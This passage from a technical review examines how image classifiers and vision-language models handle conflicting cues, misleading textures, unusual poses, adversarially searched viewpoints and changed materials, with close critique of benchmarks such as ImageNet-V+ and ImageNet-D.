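- **Foreground and background:** one picture partly covers another.
- **Colour channels:** the light and dark parts of three pictures become the red, green and blue parts of one.
- **Coarse and fine detail:** the broad light and dark areas come from one picture and the fine detail from another.
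- **Amplitude and phase:** a mathematical method breaks each picture into waves. The strengths of the waves come from one picture and their positions from the other.
- **Object and text:** the name of another category is written across the object.

The study tested VLMs from 2025 and 2026 and collected ten human answers per picture online. Each picture came with 16 possible answers. Models mostly named one of the cues, but their preferences varied widely, even between sizes of the same model. People favoured coarse detail in 79.5% of answers, while no model exceeded 61%. Model size had a consistent effect only when object and text conflicted. In that case, the smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the object in 29% of answers and the largest in 97%.

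The researchers again searched for prompts, but this time they used different object categories for the search and the final test. They also trained "steering tokens", 32 vectors that join the picture's patches inside the image encoder and then pass into the language model. Training changes only these vectors and leaves the VLM as it was. It minimises

L = −log pₜ − λ log Σ p꜀

where pₜ is the probability of the target cue's category and the sum adds the probabilities of all the categories present in the picture. The first term favours the target, and the second discourages answers that are not in the picture at all. Each target cue needs its own set of tokens.

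The table gives the share of Qwen3.5-9B's cue-matching answers that matched the target cue, for object categories not used to train the tokens.

| Target cue | People, neutral question | Neutral prompt | Best prompt | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left picture | 51.2% | 53.3% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Text | 32.5% | 12.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Background | 40.5% | 47.1% | 63.2% | 97.3% |
| Coarse detail | 79.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 99.3% |
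| Fine detail | 20.5% | 44.2% | 58.2% | 87.4% |
| Green channel | 71.2% | 47.1% | 48.8% | 86.2% |
| Blue channel | 8.8% | 20.3% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| Amplitude | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Prompts worked almost perfectly for position and text, but only moderately for background and detail. Larger Qwen3.5 models followed prompts better on average, whereas the 2024 study found no benefit from a larger language model. Steering tokens greatly improved control over background and detail, but failed for amplitude and did little for the blue channel. In another VLM, InternVL3.5-8B, steering tokens could push the colour channels above 90%, but then 12% to 28% of answers named something not in the picture.

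Adding five worked examples to the prompt, each with the desired answer, barely helped. With such examples, Qwen3.5-9B chose the text in only 2.5% of its answers. Yet when the researchers asked the models to explain the examples, between 74% and 100% of the explanations correctly identified the rule, which was to read the text.

### Encoder or language model

To find out where steering fails, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer's activity to identify the object each cue represented. A high score means the layer contains that information in a form that is easy to read out. Across the models, the best layers reached 96% to 99% for position and for objects and text. For the other cues, the highest scores were 86% for foreground and background, 72% for coarse and fine detail, 62% for amplitude and phase, and 49% for the colour channels.

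This ordering largely matches how well the prompts worked. Gavrikov and colleagues concluded that the image encoder often fails to pass the cue to the language model in a usable form. Worked examples on text failed differently, because the model could read the cue and describe the rule but did not apply it.

For the middle cases, the evidence against the encoder is less firm. Each probe for a two-cue conflict took at least 800,000 input values but had only 1,200 training images, so a low score may partly reflect too few examples. Probes could also read the background fairly easily, yet the best prompts raised the background score to only 54% to 68% across the four main models, so the language model may be responsible for part of the shortfall. Steering tokens act on both the encoder and the language model, so their success doesn't show which one is responsible.

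### Textures and confident errors in ordinary photographs

Cue-conflict images test textures that researchers picked in advance. Hoak and colleagues instead let networks reveal which textures they connect with which categories. They gave ImageNet-trained networks 362,880 generated pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded the answers. For texture i and category j, they define the texture association value as

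TAVᵢⱼ = P(j | i) × (1 − Hᵢ) × P(i | j) × (1 − Hⱼ).

P(j | i) is the share of pictures of texture i that the network puts in category j, and P(i | j) is the share of texture pictures in category j that show texture i. Hᵢ and Hⱼ are entropies. Hᵢ measures how widely the network spreads pictures of texture i over categories, and Hⱼ measures how widely the texture pictures in category j spread over textures. The formula makes sense if both entropies are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The value is high only when both shares are high. Suppose the network labels 80 of 100 waffled pictures "waffle iron" and also gives that label to 20 other texture pictures. Both shares are then 0.8, and their product is 0.64 before the entropy terms reduce it.

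ResNet-50 associated waffled textures with waffle irons, and grids with window screens. It classified more than 25,000 of the texture pictures, about 7%, with nearly complete confidence. Texture alone can therefore produce a confident answer, and that answer is sometimes reasonable, since a close-up of a grid may look just like a window screen.

Hoak and colleagues labelled real photographs by texture, choosing for each one the texture whose row of association values best matched the network's output. The network's confidence was up to 40% higher when a photograph had the usual texture of the category it chose. The researchers also tested ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs selected because ResNet-50 models misclassified them. More than 90% of these photographs had a texture other than the usual one for their true category, and up to 60% had a texture that matched the wrong answer but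 not the right one. The researchers concluded that misleading textures explain these confident errors.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because picking one of the 56 textures at random would miss the true category's usual texture about 98% of the time. The 60% figure is far above chance, but the method infers the texture from the network's own output, which in ImageNet-A favours a wrong category by design. The researchers checked the method against human judgement only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A fairer test would be to ask people to label the textures in ImageNet-A without seeing the network's answers, or to change the suspected texture and see whether the error disappears.

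## Unusual poses and adversarial viewpoints

Photographs tend to show objects from familiar angles, just as they show them with familiar textures. A school bus, for example, nearly always appears upright, seen from the front or the side. Tests of unusual poses turn the object or move the camera and measure how much accuracy a classifier loses. ObjectNet's photographs vary the object's rotation, the room and the viewpoint. Most of the tests below instead use 3D computer models, so the tester can set the angle exactly and keep other properties fixed.

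### What different rotations can hide

An in-plane rotation turns an object about the camera's line of sight, like the hand of a clock, so the same surfaces stay visible. Any other rotation is out-of-plane, and it brings some surfaces into view and hides others. For example, when a corkscrew points at the camera, almost none of its length is visible.

| Change | What stays visible | What it can hide |
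|---|---|---|
| Rotate the whole image | The same surfaces and surroundings | Which way is up |
| Turn the object in the plane of the image | The same surfaces | Which way is up, and how the object fits its surroundings |
| Turn the object out of the plane | Different surfaces | Distinctive parts, or most of the object's length |
| Move the camera around the object | Different surfaces | The same parts as an out-of-plane turn, and the usual background |
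| Move the camera closer, further away or sideways | Nearly the same surfaces | Fine detail, or parts outside the frame |

Moving the camera around an object produces the same picture as turning the object if the background is plain and the light is even. In a real room the pictures differ. Photographing a chair from above shows the seat against the floor, while tipping the chair towards a level camera shows it against the wall.

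Rotating an object within the image plane removes almost no information about it, so if accuracy falls, the likely cause is that the network has rarely seen the object in that orientation. Rotating it out of the plane may also hide features that any viewer, human or machine, would need to recognize it. Reliance on a spurious cue is a less plausible explanation here than it was for backgrounds, because being upright does little to distinguish a bus from a chair.

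### Random poses of 30 rendered objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception-v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, on computer renderings of 30 objects from 30 ImageNet categories. Twenty were vehicles and ten were street objects such as traffic lights. The background was plain, in ImageNet's average colour, so that the network could not use context. The network was right 83% of the time on ordinary upright views, compared with 77% on ImageNet photographs, so the renderings were not hard to recognise.

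A pose has three rotation angles and three position coordinates. The researchers drew all six values at random, requiring only that the object's centre stay inside the frame. The network's median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09%.

The 3% figure reflects size and position as well as rotation. The random distances spanned 28 units, whereas the ordinary views used distances of 4 to 8, so some random poses showed the object at less than a third of its usual width. When an object was centred near the edge of the frame, much of it was cut off. The network's correct answers were concentrated among poses close to the camera. Some of the pictures were probably too small or incomplete for people to recognise either, but there is no human score to compare with the 3%.

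A second experiment changed one number at a time. For each object, the researchers took 100 poses that the network had classified correctly and tried 100 random new values of each number. The table gives medians.

| What changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
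| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area |
| Yaw (turning about a vertical axis) | 69% | 10° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) | 83% | 8° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9° |

Changes in yaw harmed recognition less than changes in pitch or roll, as expected, since the network had seen vehicles from many sides but nearly always upright. The last column makes the network look more fragile than it usually is because it records the worst result of many attempts. Also, if a network succeeds in only a small region of poses, a starting pose drawn from that region will often lie near its edge, where a small change can cause an error.

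Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often. Repeated random sampling produced the target label in 78% of attempts. A second method succeeded in 92% of attempts by nudging each pose parameter slightly up and down, measuring how the target label's probability changed, and moving in the direction that raised it.

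AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of them. These percentages are weak evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of random poses. The stronger evidence is that 28% of ResNet-50's wrong labels matched Inception-v3's, out of 999 possible wrong labels. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, failed on 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects it had categories for.

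Training an AlexNet on misclassified poses of the 30 objects together with the ordinary ImageNet pictures reduced its error rate on random poses of those objects from 99.7% to 6.7%. Most of the pictures therefore contained enough information for the network to identify an object it had been trained on. On seven new objects from the same categories, the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%, which shows that the network had mostly learned what the particular training objects look like from every side.

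### Thirty-eight networks and three kinds of rotation

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) repeated the test with newer networks and gentler changes. They rendered 17 objects, including a jeep, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, and rotated each one about one axis at a time without changing its size. Two of the three backgrounds were photographs of the object's usual surroundings, and the third was grey. They used pictures of the same objects within 10 degrees of upright as the control.

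All 38 networks did worse on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points (29.5 on average). Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large CNN pretrained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. CNNs and transformers did about equally well, as did networks trained with and without labels. Networks pretrained on very large collections did better, except for CLIP models, which had no further training on ImageNet's categories. But more data did not guarantee better results, since a smaller EfficientNet trained by the Noisy Student method did no better than many networks with far less data, and the SWAG models, pretrained on 3.6 billion images, did not beat Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2.

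These results are far better than Inception-v3's 3%, partly because the poses were easier. When Abbas and Deny turned the objects about all three axes together, accuracy fell by another 6 to 16.5 points. When they also varied the size, the total drop from upright objects of a fixed size grew to between 24.5 and 78 points. They could predict the combined result fairly well by multiplying the accuracy for rotation alone by the accuracy for size alone. For example, a network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 70% of resized ones would be right on about 56% of objects that are both rotated and resized. Moderate weaknesses can therefore combine to produce the very low accuracy that Alcorn and colleagues found when everything varied at once.

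In-plane rotations hurt most networks' performance nearly as much as out-of-plane rotations. All the networks performed worst when the object was rotated 90 degrees out of the plane, perhaps because a long object is most likely to point at the camera at that angle.

Abbas and Deny then compared rotating only the object with rotating the whole picture. Both change the object in the same way, so any difference in accuracy must come from the background. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, but the strongest did better when it turned with the object, and they also improved when the researchers removed the natural backgrounds. Abbas and Deny concluded that weaker networks get useful evidence from an upright background, while a mismatch, such as an overturned truck on an upright street, misleads the best ones. Context therefore causes some of the best networks' drop in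 accuracy. Noisy Student, whose training included rotated pictures, handled rotated images very well but still lost accuracy when only the object turned.

The drop was much smaller in photographs. This test used about 10,000 pictures from Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a dataset made by workers who walked around everyday objects with a camera. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on a newer set of ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. Someone who walks around a chair sees it from many sides but rarely from below, and never upside down, so CO3D includes few of the hardest angles.

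### People with unlimited time and with 40 milliseconds

Some of Noisy Student's errors were ones that people would make too, such as confusing the hammerhead with another shark when its head was out of sight. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured how well people do. They rendered objects from 51 ImageNet categories without a background and showed Noisy Student 180 random rotations of each. For every object they kept one upright picture, one rotated picture that the network got right and, if there was one, a rotated picture that it got wrong. This produced 147 pictures, each with one correct and one wrong answer to choose from. The wrong answer was the label the network had mistakenly given or, where it had made no mistake, usually its second-ranked label.

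Twenty-four people took the test. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering noise. All of them then repeated the test with no time limit, and took about two seconds per picture.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
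| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing between the two options would give 50%. Claude 3 Opus could score lower because any other answer counted as wrong, and because many of the wrong options were answers another network had already chosen.

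Almost half of the rotated pictures were in the test because Noisy Student had failed on them. Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the comparison against networks, and their results suggest that it does. The five vision networks correctly identified 54% of the pictures that Noisy Student had got wrong and 80% of those it had got right. Ollikka and colleagues put Noisy Student's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If 14.5% of the test pictures had been ones that Noisy Student got wrong, the five networks would have scored about 76% (0.855 × 80 + 0.145 × 54) instead of 67%.

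However, selection cannot explain the whole gap. The pictures that Noisy Student got right should favour networks, since one network had already succeeded on them. People were still nearly perfect on these pictures, while the best of the five networks reached 82%. The rendering does not explain the gap either, because the five networks scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned by no more than 10 degrees.

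The human scores show that the rotated pictures contain enough information to choose between the two names, but that people need time to use it. Rotation did not lower people's scores when they could look for as long as they liked, but it lowered them by 20 points after a 40-millisecond view. The two conditions also differed slightly in other ways. In the unlimited test, the two names appeared alongside the picture, so a person could check each name against it, and everyone had already glimpsed the same pictures. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have made a negligible difference.

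People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the networks but made mistakes on different pictures. The networks called a stretcher a matchstick, apparently because its legs looked like matches, while most people identified it correctly. People had trouble with a jellyfish that the networks recognised, perhaps because a brief view shows an outline that could also be a lampshade's.

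The two Gemini models had almost matched people's performance by 2024. It is hard to tell whether they compared each name with the picture, as people can, or had seen more objects at odd angles, because Google had not published what they were trained on. The developers of all the large language models in the table have since replaced them, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

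### Views that hide the object and views that are merely rare

Some pictures show too little of an object for anyone to be sure what it is. A painting seen edge-on, for example, looks like a thin line. Vision researchers call such an angle an accidental viewpoint. The back of a cushion, by contrast, may be fully visible but uncommon in training photographs.

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, tried to separate these cases in nine foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, or features, for other programs to use. They reasoned that a small movement of the camera should hardly change the features. For a viewpoint v with a set N of neighbouring viewpoints, they defined

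instability(v) = (1/|N|) Σᵤ d(f(v), f(u))

where u runs over the neighbours, f gives the features and d is the cosine distance, which is small when two lists of features have similar proportions. They called a view unstable if its score was among the highest 3%. A clustering program then divided the unstable views into two groups. The tighter group consisted largely of accidental views, and the researchers treated the other as rare views.

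The researchers used renderings of 8,200 household products, each shown from 72 angles, and the real objects in CO3D. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers built on the features. In the rows marked "trained layer", they trained one new layer to name the categories.

| Model and collection | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, products (top five answers) | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
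| CLIP, real objects | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |
| CLIP with trained layer, products | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| CLIP with trained layer, real objects | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| DINOv2 with trained layer, real objects | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP with trained layer, real objects | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |

Accidental views reduced accuracy the most in every row. SigLIP lost less than a point on rare views of real objects but 19 points on accidental ones. This would be expected if good training can make up for a view being rare but not for information missing from the image. With the trained layer, CLIP still named 63% of the products in accidental views. It may have learned which categories tend to look like thin lines, since a thin line is more likely to be wall art than a sofa.

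The models agreed much more on which views were accidental than on which were rare. The overlap between two models, calculated as the number of views both put in a group divided by the number at least one put there, averaged 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for rare ones. An object's shape and the camera's position determine whether a view is accidental, whereas rarity depends on each model's training.

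The division into groups is approximate. On 2,000 views that a person labelled as accidental or not, the models' groups matched the person's labels 78% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 90% when the researchers counted every unstable view as accidental, so the "rare" group must include many views that look accidental to a person. Some of the accuracy lost on rare views is therefore also due to missing information.

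LLaVA-1.5, a VLM that uses CLIP's image encoder, described a dresser as a book from an accidental viewpoint and a mattress as a computer from a rare one. Michalkiewicz and colleagues suggest that closed laptops are much more common than mattresses in pictures taken from that angle. If so, the model was using the angle as a clue to the category, which would make viewpoint a spurious cue in this case.

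### ViewFool: searching for the worst viewpoints

The tests described so far needed a ready-made 3D model or many photographs of each object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) builds a 3D model of a real object from photographs, then searches it for adversarial viewpoints, meaning camera positions from which a classifier fails.

The model is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network trained on a single object. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction, and its output is the colour and density at that point. To find the colour of a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through the pixel and samples points along it. If point i has colour cᵢ and blocks a share αᵢ of the light, the pixel's colour is

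C = Σᵢ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ

where Tᵢ is the share of light that passes through all the points in front of i. If the ray first meets a red haze that blocks a quarter of the light and then a solid blue wall, the pixel is one quarter red and three quarters blue.

The method has four steps:

1. Take about 100 photographs of the object from different sides. A program works out where the camera was for each.
2. Train the NeRF until its pictures from those positions match the photographs. It can then draw the object from new positions.
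3. Start with a broad probability distribution over six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. Limits on each number are meant to keep the object recognisable.
4. Draw 50 viewpoints from the distribution, render them and record how badly the classifier does on each. Shift the distribution towards the worse ones, and repeat 100 times.

The search looks for the distribution p that maximises

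E[L] + λH(p)

where E[L] is the classifier's average loss (a measure of how wrong it is) over viewpoints drawn from p, and H(p) is the entropy, which is larger when p is more spread out. Without the second term, the search would narrow down to a single worst viewpoint. That would be of little use in practice, because nobody can hold a camera in exactly the right place, and because the classifier might be reacting to a flaw in the NeRF's picture. With λ at 0.01, the spread of one angle rose from 5 to 22 degrees, while the error rate within the distribution fell only from 92% to 89%.

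Dong and colleagues first tried the method on 100 3D computer models, for which they could check the NeRF's pictures against the original. ResNet-50 misclassified 19% of the pictures used to build the NeRFs, and ViT-B/16 misclassified 21%.

| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 errors | ViT-B/16 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random, within the same limits | 54% | 48% |
| Drawn from the distribution the search found | 89% | 82% |
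| Centre of that distribution, drawn by the NeRF | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of that distribution, drawn from the original model | 91% | 88% |

The last two rows show that flaws in the NeRF's pictures account for a few of the errors, but not many.

The researchers then photographed eight real objects on white paper, ran the search against ResNet-50 and filmed each object from angles close to the worst viewpoint. The network was wrong in 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of them, including a pineapple, a shoe and a toy-sized school bus. It was never wrong about the orange, which looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues had also found that ball-shaped objects were much easier to recognise in random poses.

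### ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+

ImageNet-V is a fixed test set of 10,000 pictures on white backgrounds, 100 for each of the 100 computer models, showing them from viewpoints that ViewFool found by attacking ResNet-50. Dong and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on it. Most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a very large vision transformer trained partly by filling in missing patches of pictures (MAE ViT-H). Many of the pictures show objects upside down or from directly above. Dong and colleagues describe them as easy for people, but they judged this by looking at the pictures themselves and did not run a human test.

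*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, introduced ImageNet-V+, a test ten times as large. It is based on 1,000 3D models of objects, ten for each of 100 ImageNet categories. The search method, GMVFool, describes the viewpoints that cause errors with several overlapping distributions instead of one, so it can cover failures both from above and from behind. It also uses a faster kind of NeRF and takes 3 minutes per object, compared with 8 hours for ViewFool. ImageNet-V+ contains about 100,000 pictures from viewpoints that GMVFool found by attacking ViT-B/16. MAE ViT-H was again the best of 40 standard classifiers, with 29.37% accuracy.

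Scores depend on which classifier the viewpoint search targeted. When each is tested against a search targeting it, ViT-B/16 is more robust than ResNet-50. On ImageNet-V+, however, ViT-B/16 scores 11.8% and ResNet-50 scores 15.7%, presumably because the test contains the worst viewpoints for ViT-B/16. Like other tests built by selecting errors, ImageNet-V+ is a poor guide to how often a classifier would fail in ordinary use.

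In an extended version of the study, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), models trained on images and text did better.

| Model | Same objects, ordinary range of views | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 53.4% | 2.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 66.6% | 38.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.2% | 48.5% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 83.8% | 57.9% |

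BLIP-2 scored highest, at 57.9%, almost twice the score of the best standard classifier. BLIP-2 still scored 26 points lower than it did on ordinary views of the same objects.

### Training on the worst viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues also used the search to train classifiers. Their method is a contest between two parts. One part looks for viewpoints that make the classifier fail, and the other changes the classifier so that it succeeds on them. In symbols, the training looks for

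min_W Σᵢ max_{pᵢ} { E[L] + λH(pᵢ) }

where W stands for the classifier's weights and pᵢ is the distribution of viewpoints for object i. The expression in braces is the one that ViewFool maximises. The training goes through these steps:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary photographs from the 100 categories, and build a NeRF for each training object.
2. Run GMVFool on every object to find the viewpoints on which this classifier does worst.
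3. Draw viewpoints for each object. Half of the time they come from the object's own distribution and half of the time from that of another object in the same category. Ruan and colleagues found that different sofas, for instance, tend to cause errors from similar angles.
4. Render these views, mix them with ordinary photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32, and adjust the weights to reduce the errors on both.
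5. As the classifier improves, the old viewpoints stop being the worst ones. Rerun the search for one randomly chosen object in each category, since updating all of them would take too long, and return to step 3. The whole training makes 60 passes.

The researchers trained on nine objects in each category and tested on the tenth. They also trained classifiers on renderings from each object's usual angles and on renderings from random angles.

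| Added training pictures | ResNet-50, worst views | ResNet-50, photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views | ViT-B/16, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 85.6% | 29.1% | 92.9% |
| Renderings from usual angles | 19.3% | 85.8% | 46.5% | 92.8% |
| Renderings from random angles | 33.5% | 85.8% | 67.3% | 92.8% |
| Renderings from the worst angles | 59.6% | 85.7% | 83.1% | 92.6% |

Accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The viewpoint-trained ViT-B/16 scored 75.49% on ImageNet-V+, more than twice the 29.37% of the best standard classifier. In the extended study, a Swin-B transformer with the same training reached 79.25%.

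The extended study also calculated how far the camera can move before the classifier's answer could change. The answer is decided by a vote over predictions from many slightly different viewpoints. The margin of the vote determines a radius within which the answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to stay the same for all camera movements. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to turns of up to 18, 7 and 3 degrees about the three axes. Viewpoint training raised the average radius for ViT-B/16 from 0.167 to 0.201, a modest gain compared with the rise in accuracy. The calculation needs a NeRF of the object, so it cannot provide this guarantee for a single photograph.

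### Did the trained model have an advantage?

ImageNet-V+ and the training set were drawn from the same 1,000 objects. If ImageNet-V+ includes all of them, the trained ViT-B/16 had been trained on nine in ten of the test objects, while the 40 standard classifiers had been trained on none. Such overlap can greatly affect results, as Alcorn and colleagues' trained network misclassified 7% of poses for objects from its training set and 89% for new objects.

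Familiarity with the objects is probably not the main reason for the high score, though. The trained ViT-B/16 was right on 83% of the worst views of the held-out objects, higher than its score on ImageNet-V+. Unlike with Alcorn and colleagues' network, what it learned carried over to new objects in the same categories, perhaps because it trained on nine objects per category instead of one. The trained ResNet-50 scored only 31% on ImageNet-V+, compared with 60% on the held-out objects, which is the opposite of what familiarity would predict.

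The held-out objects came from the same collection and renderer as the training objects, and familiarity with such pictures clearly helped. Training on renderings from usual angles alone raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on the worst views by 17 points. Renderings from random angles added another 21 points, and searching for the worst angles added the last 16. The search produced less than a third of the total gain for ViT-B/16 and about half for ResNet-50.

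The trained model may also have had fewer labels to choose from, because Ruan and colleagues trained it on 100 categories, while the 40 standard classifiers had learned all 1,000. A model without the label "matchstick", for example, cannot mistake a stretcher for a matchstick. For these reasons, the difference between 29% and 75% overstates how much the search for bad viewpoints achieved.

Results on the older ImageNet-V were more modest. ResNet-50 scored 28.2% with ordinary training, 32.8% after training on random views and 39.0% after training on the worst ones. On most collections of real photographs, viewpoint training added only 1 or 2 points.

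## Changed materials: ImageNet-D and shape matching across materials

A steel kettle and a glass kettle can have the same shape but look very different, and people call both of them kettles. Tests of changed materials measure whether a model can also recognize an object or shape when its material changes. In ImageNet-D, classifiers have to name objects in generated pictures, such as a leather backpack. In shape-matching tests, vision-language models (VLMs) have to find the same three-dimensional shape after its material has changed.

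### How material differs from texture

Texture is an important clue to what an object is made of, but *The representation of material categories in the brain* notes that reflectance and transparency also matter. A chrome ball and a grey rubber ball may both be smooth and unpatterned, but the chrome ball reflects a distorted image of the room, so it looks different in another room. A pattern printed on the rubber ball would stay the same.

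Material can also affect an object's form. Adelson (2001), in *On seeing stuff*, mentions the mineralogists' term "habit", a combination of shape and texture that can characterise a material. A cloth bag sags, for example, but a steel one does not. Rendering software can remove this difference by giving both materials exactly the same shape, but the shape may still be harder to see in one of them. Ohara, Kim and Koida (2020), in *The Effect of Material Properties on the Perceived Shape of Three-Dimensional Objects*, asked people to rate how strongly rendered objects bulged in depth, and found that solid transparent objects looked flatter than the same objects with opaque surfaces. A model may therefore fail on a glass object because the shape is harder to see, rather than because the model relies on the object's usual material.

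### How ImageNet-D is made

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. They took the 113 categories that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet and combined each one with every background, texture and material on their lists:

| Factor | Number of settings | Example prompt | Images in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A backpack in the wheat field | 3,764 |
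| Texture | 47 | A knitted backpack | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A backpack made of leather | 573 |

They then kept only the pictures that four models all got wrong. Three of these were CLIP models (ViT-L/14, a version of it for larger images, and a ResNet-50), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers had tried one to eight models for this step. Using more models lowered other models' accuracy on the remaining pictures, though adding models beyond four made less difference.

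Image generators do not always draw what the prompt asks for, so people checked the pictures. Graduate students did a first round. Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged whether they could recognise the desired object in each picture, and whether the object shown could be used as the desired object. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed hidden checks, for example by accepting a ladle as a chair. The 679 workers who passed agreed on 91% of a sample from ImageNet-D.

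These checks make it likely that the object is present, but they do not measure how well people would do on the classifiers' task, because the workers knew which object to look for and a classifier has to name the object without being told what it is. Someone who confirms that a painted ladle is a ladle might have called it a bowl, as CLIP did, if asked to name it.

### Scores for each factor

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. The table gives the accuracy of six of them.

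| Model | ImageNet | New background | New texture | New material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.4% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 7.7% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 20.6% | 22.9% | 29.3% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 52.9% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 71.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

The last three models are VLMs, and their scores are not comparable with the others because the prompt gave them only two categories to choose from, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 had rated most likely. Guessing would give 50%, so MiniGPT-4's 72.5% is only 22.5 points above chance. LLaVA scored below 50% on new materials, so it chose CLIP's wrong answer more often than the correct one. It may share some of CLIP's errors because it uses an image encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the models used to select the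 pictures.

### What the selection does to the scores

ResNet-101's drop of more than 50 points on pictures with new materials may partly reflect how the pictures were selected. Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 had got wrong, so its accuracy on the final test is zero. Before they removed the easy pictures, it was right on 95.8% of those with new backgrounds, 94.0% of those with new textures and 93.8% of those with new materials, all far above its 74.6% on ImageNet.

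The high scores before selection can be explained by easier categories and simpler pictures, so they don't show that unusual materials make objects easier to recognise. Many of ImageNet's categories are hard to tell apart, such as similar breeds of dog, while the generated pictures cover 113 mostly household objects. Image generators also tend to draw a single object clearly in the middle of the picture.

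The scores do limit how far the new materials could have lowered accuracy. Even if CLIP ViT-L/14 would have recognised every generated object in its usual material, the new materials lowered its accuracy by only 6.2 points on average. The drop could be smaller, because some errors may come from pictures where the generator failed to draw the object. It could be larger only if the generator often ignored the requested material and drew the object in its usual one.

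Hard-example selection can lower scores sharply even when the factor being tested has no effect, as in the cow and camel example. Zhang and colleagues showed how much selection alone lowers scores by applying the same kind of selection to unaltered ImageNet photographs.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs after selection | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
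| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

All three models did worse on the selected photographs than on ImageNet-D. People had checked the ImageNet-D pictures, but some of the selected photographs probably have wrong or ambiguous labels, which would lower the scores. Even so, selection alone can produce drops as large as those reported for ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude, reasonably, that generated pictures are about as good as real ones for finding errors that many models share. ImageNet-D is useful for that purpose, but its scores do not estimate the average effect of a new material.

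*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) selected ordinary photographs in a similar way, by finding objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 matched poorly with their names. Most VLMs were 20 to 30 points less accurate on the objects that both models matched poorly than on the rest, but those objects were difficult for many reasons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of material.

After selection, ImageNet-D contained 573 material pictures for 3,616 combinations of category and material, or about 16 per 100 combinations, compared with 9 for textures and 7 for backgrounds. If the researchers generated equally many pictures for each combination, new materials caused shared errors about twice as often as new backgrounds. CLIP ViT-L/14's error rate before selection was also higher for materials (6.2%) than for backgrounds (4.2%).

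### What else changes when the material changes

A prompt for a leather backpack generates a new picture rather than changing the material of an existing backpack. The generator also sets the backpack's shape, the camera angle and the surroundings, and it may set them differently for leather than for glass. The line between texture and material is also blurry, since ImageNet-D counts "knitted" as a texture and "painted" as a material.

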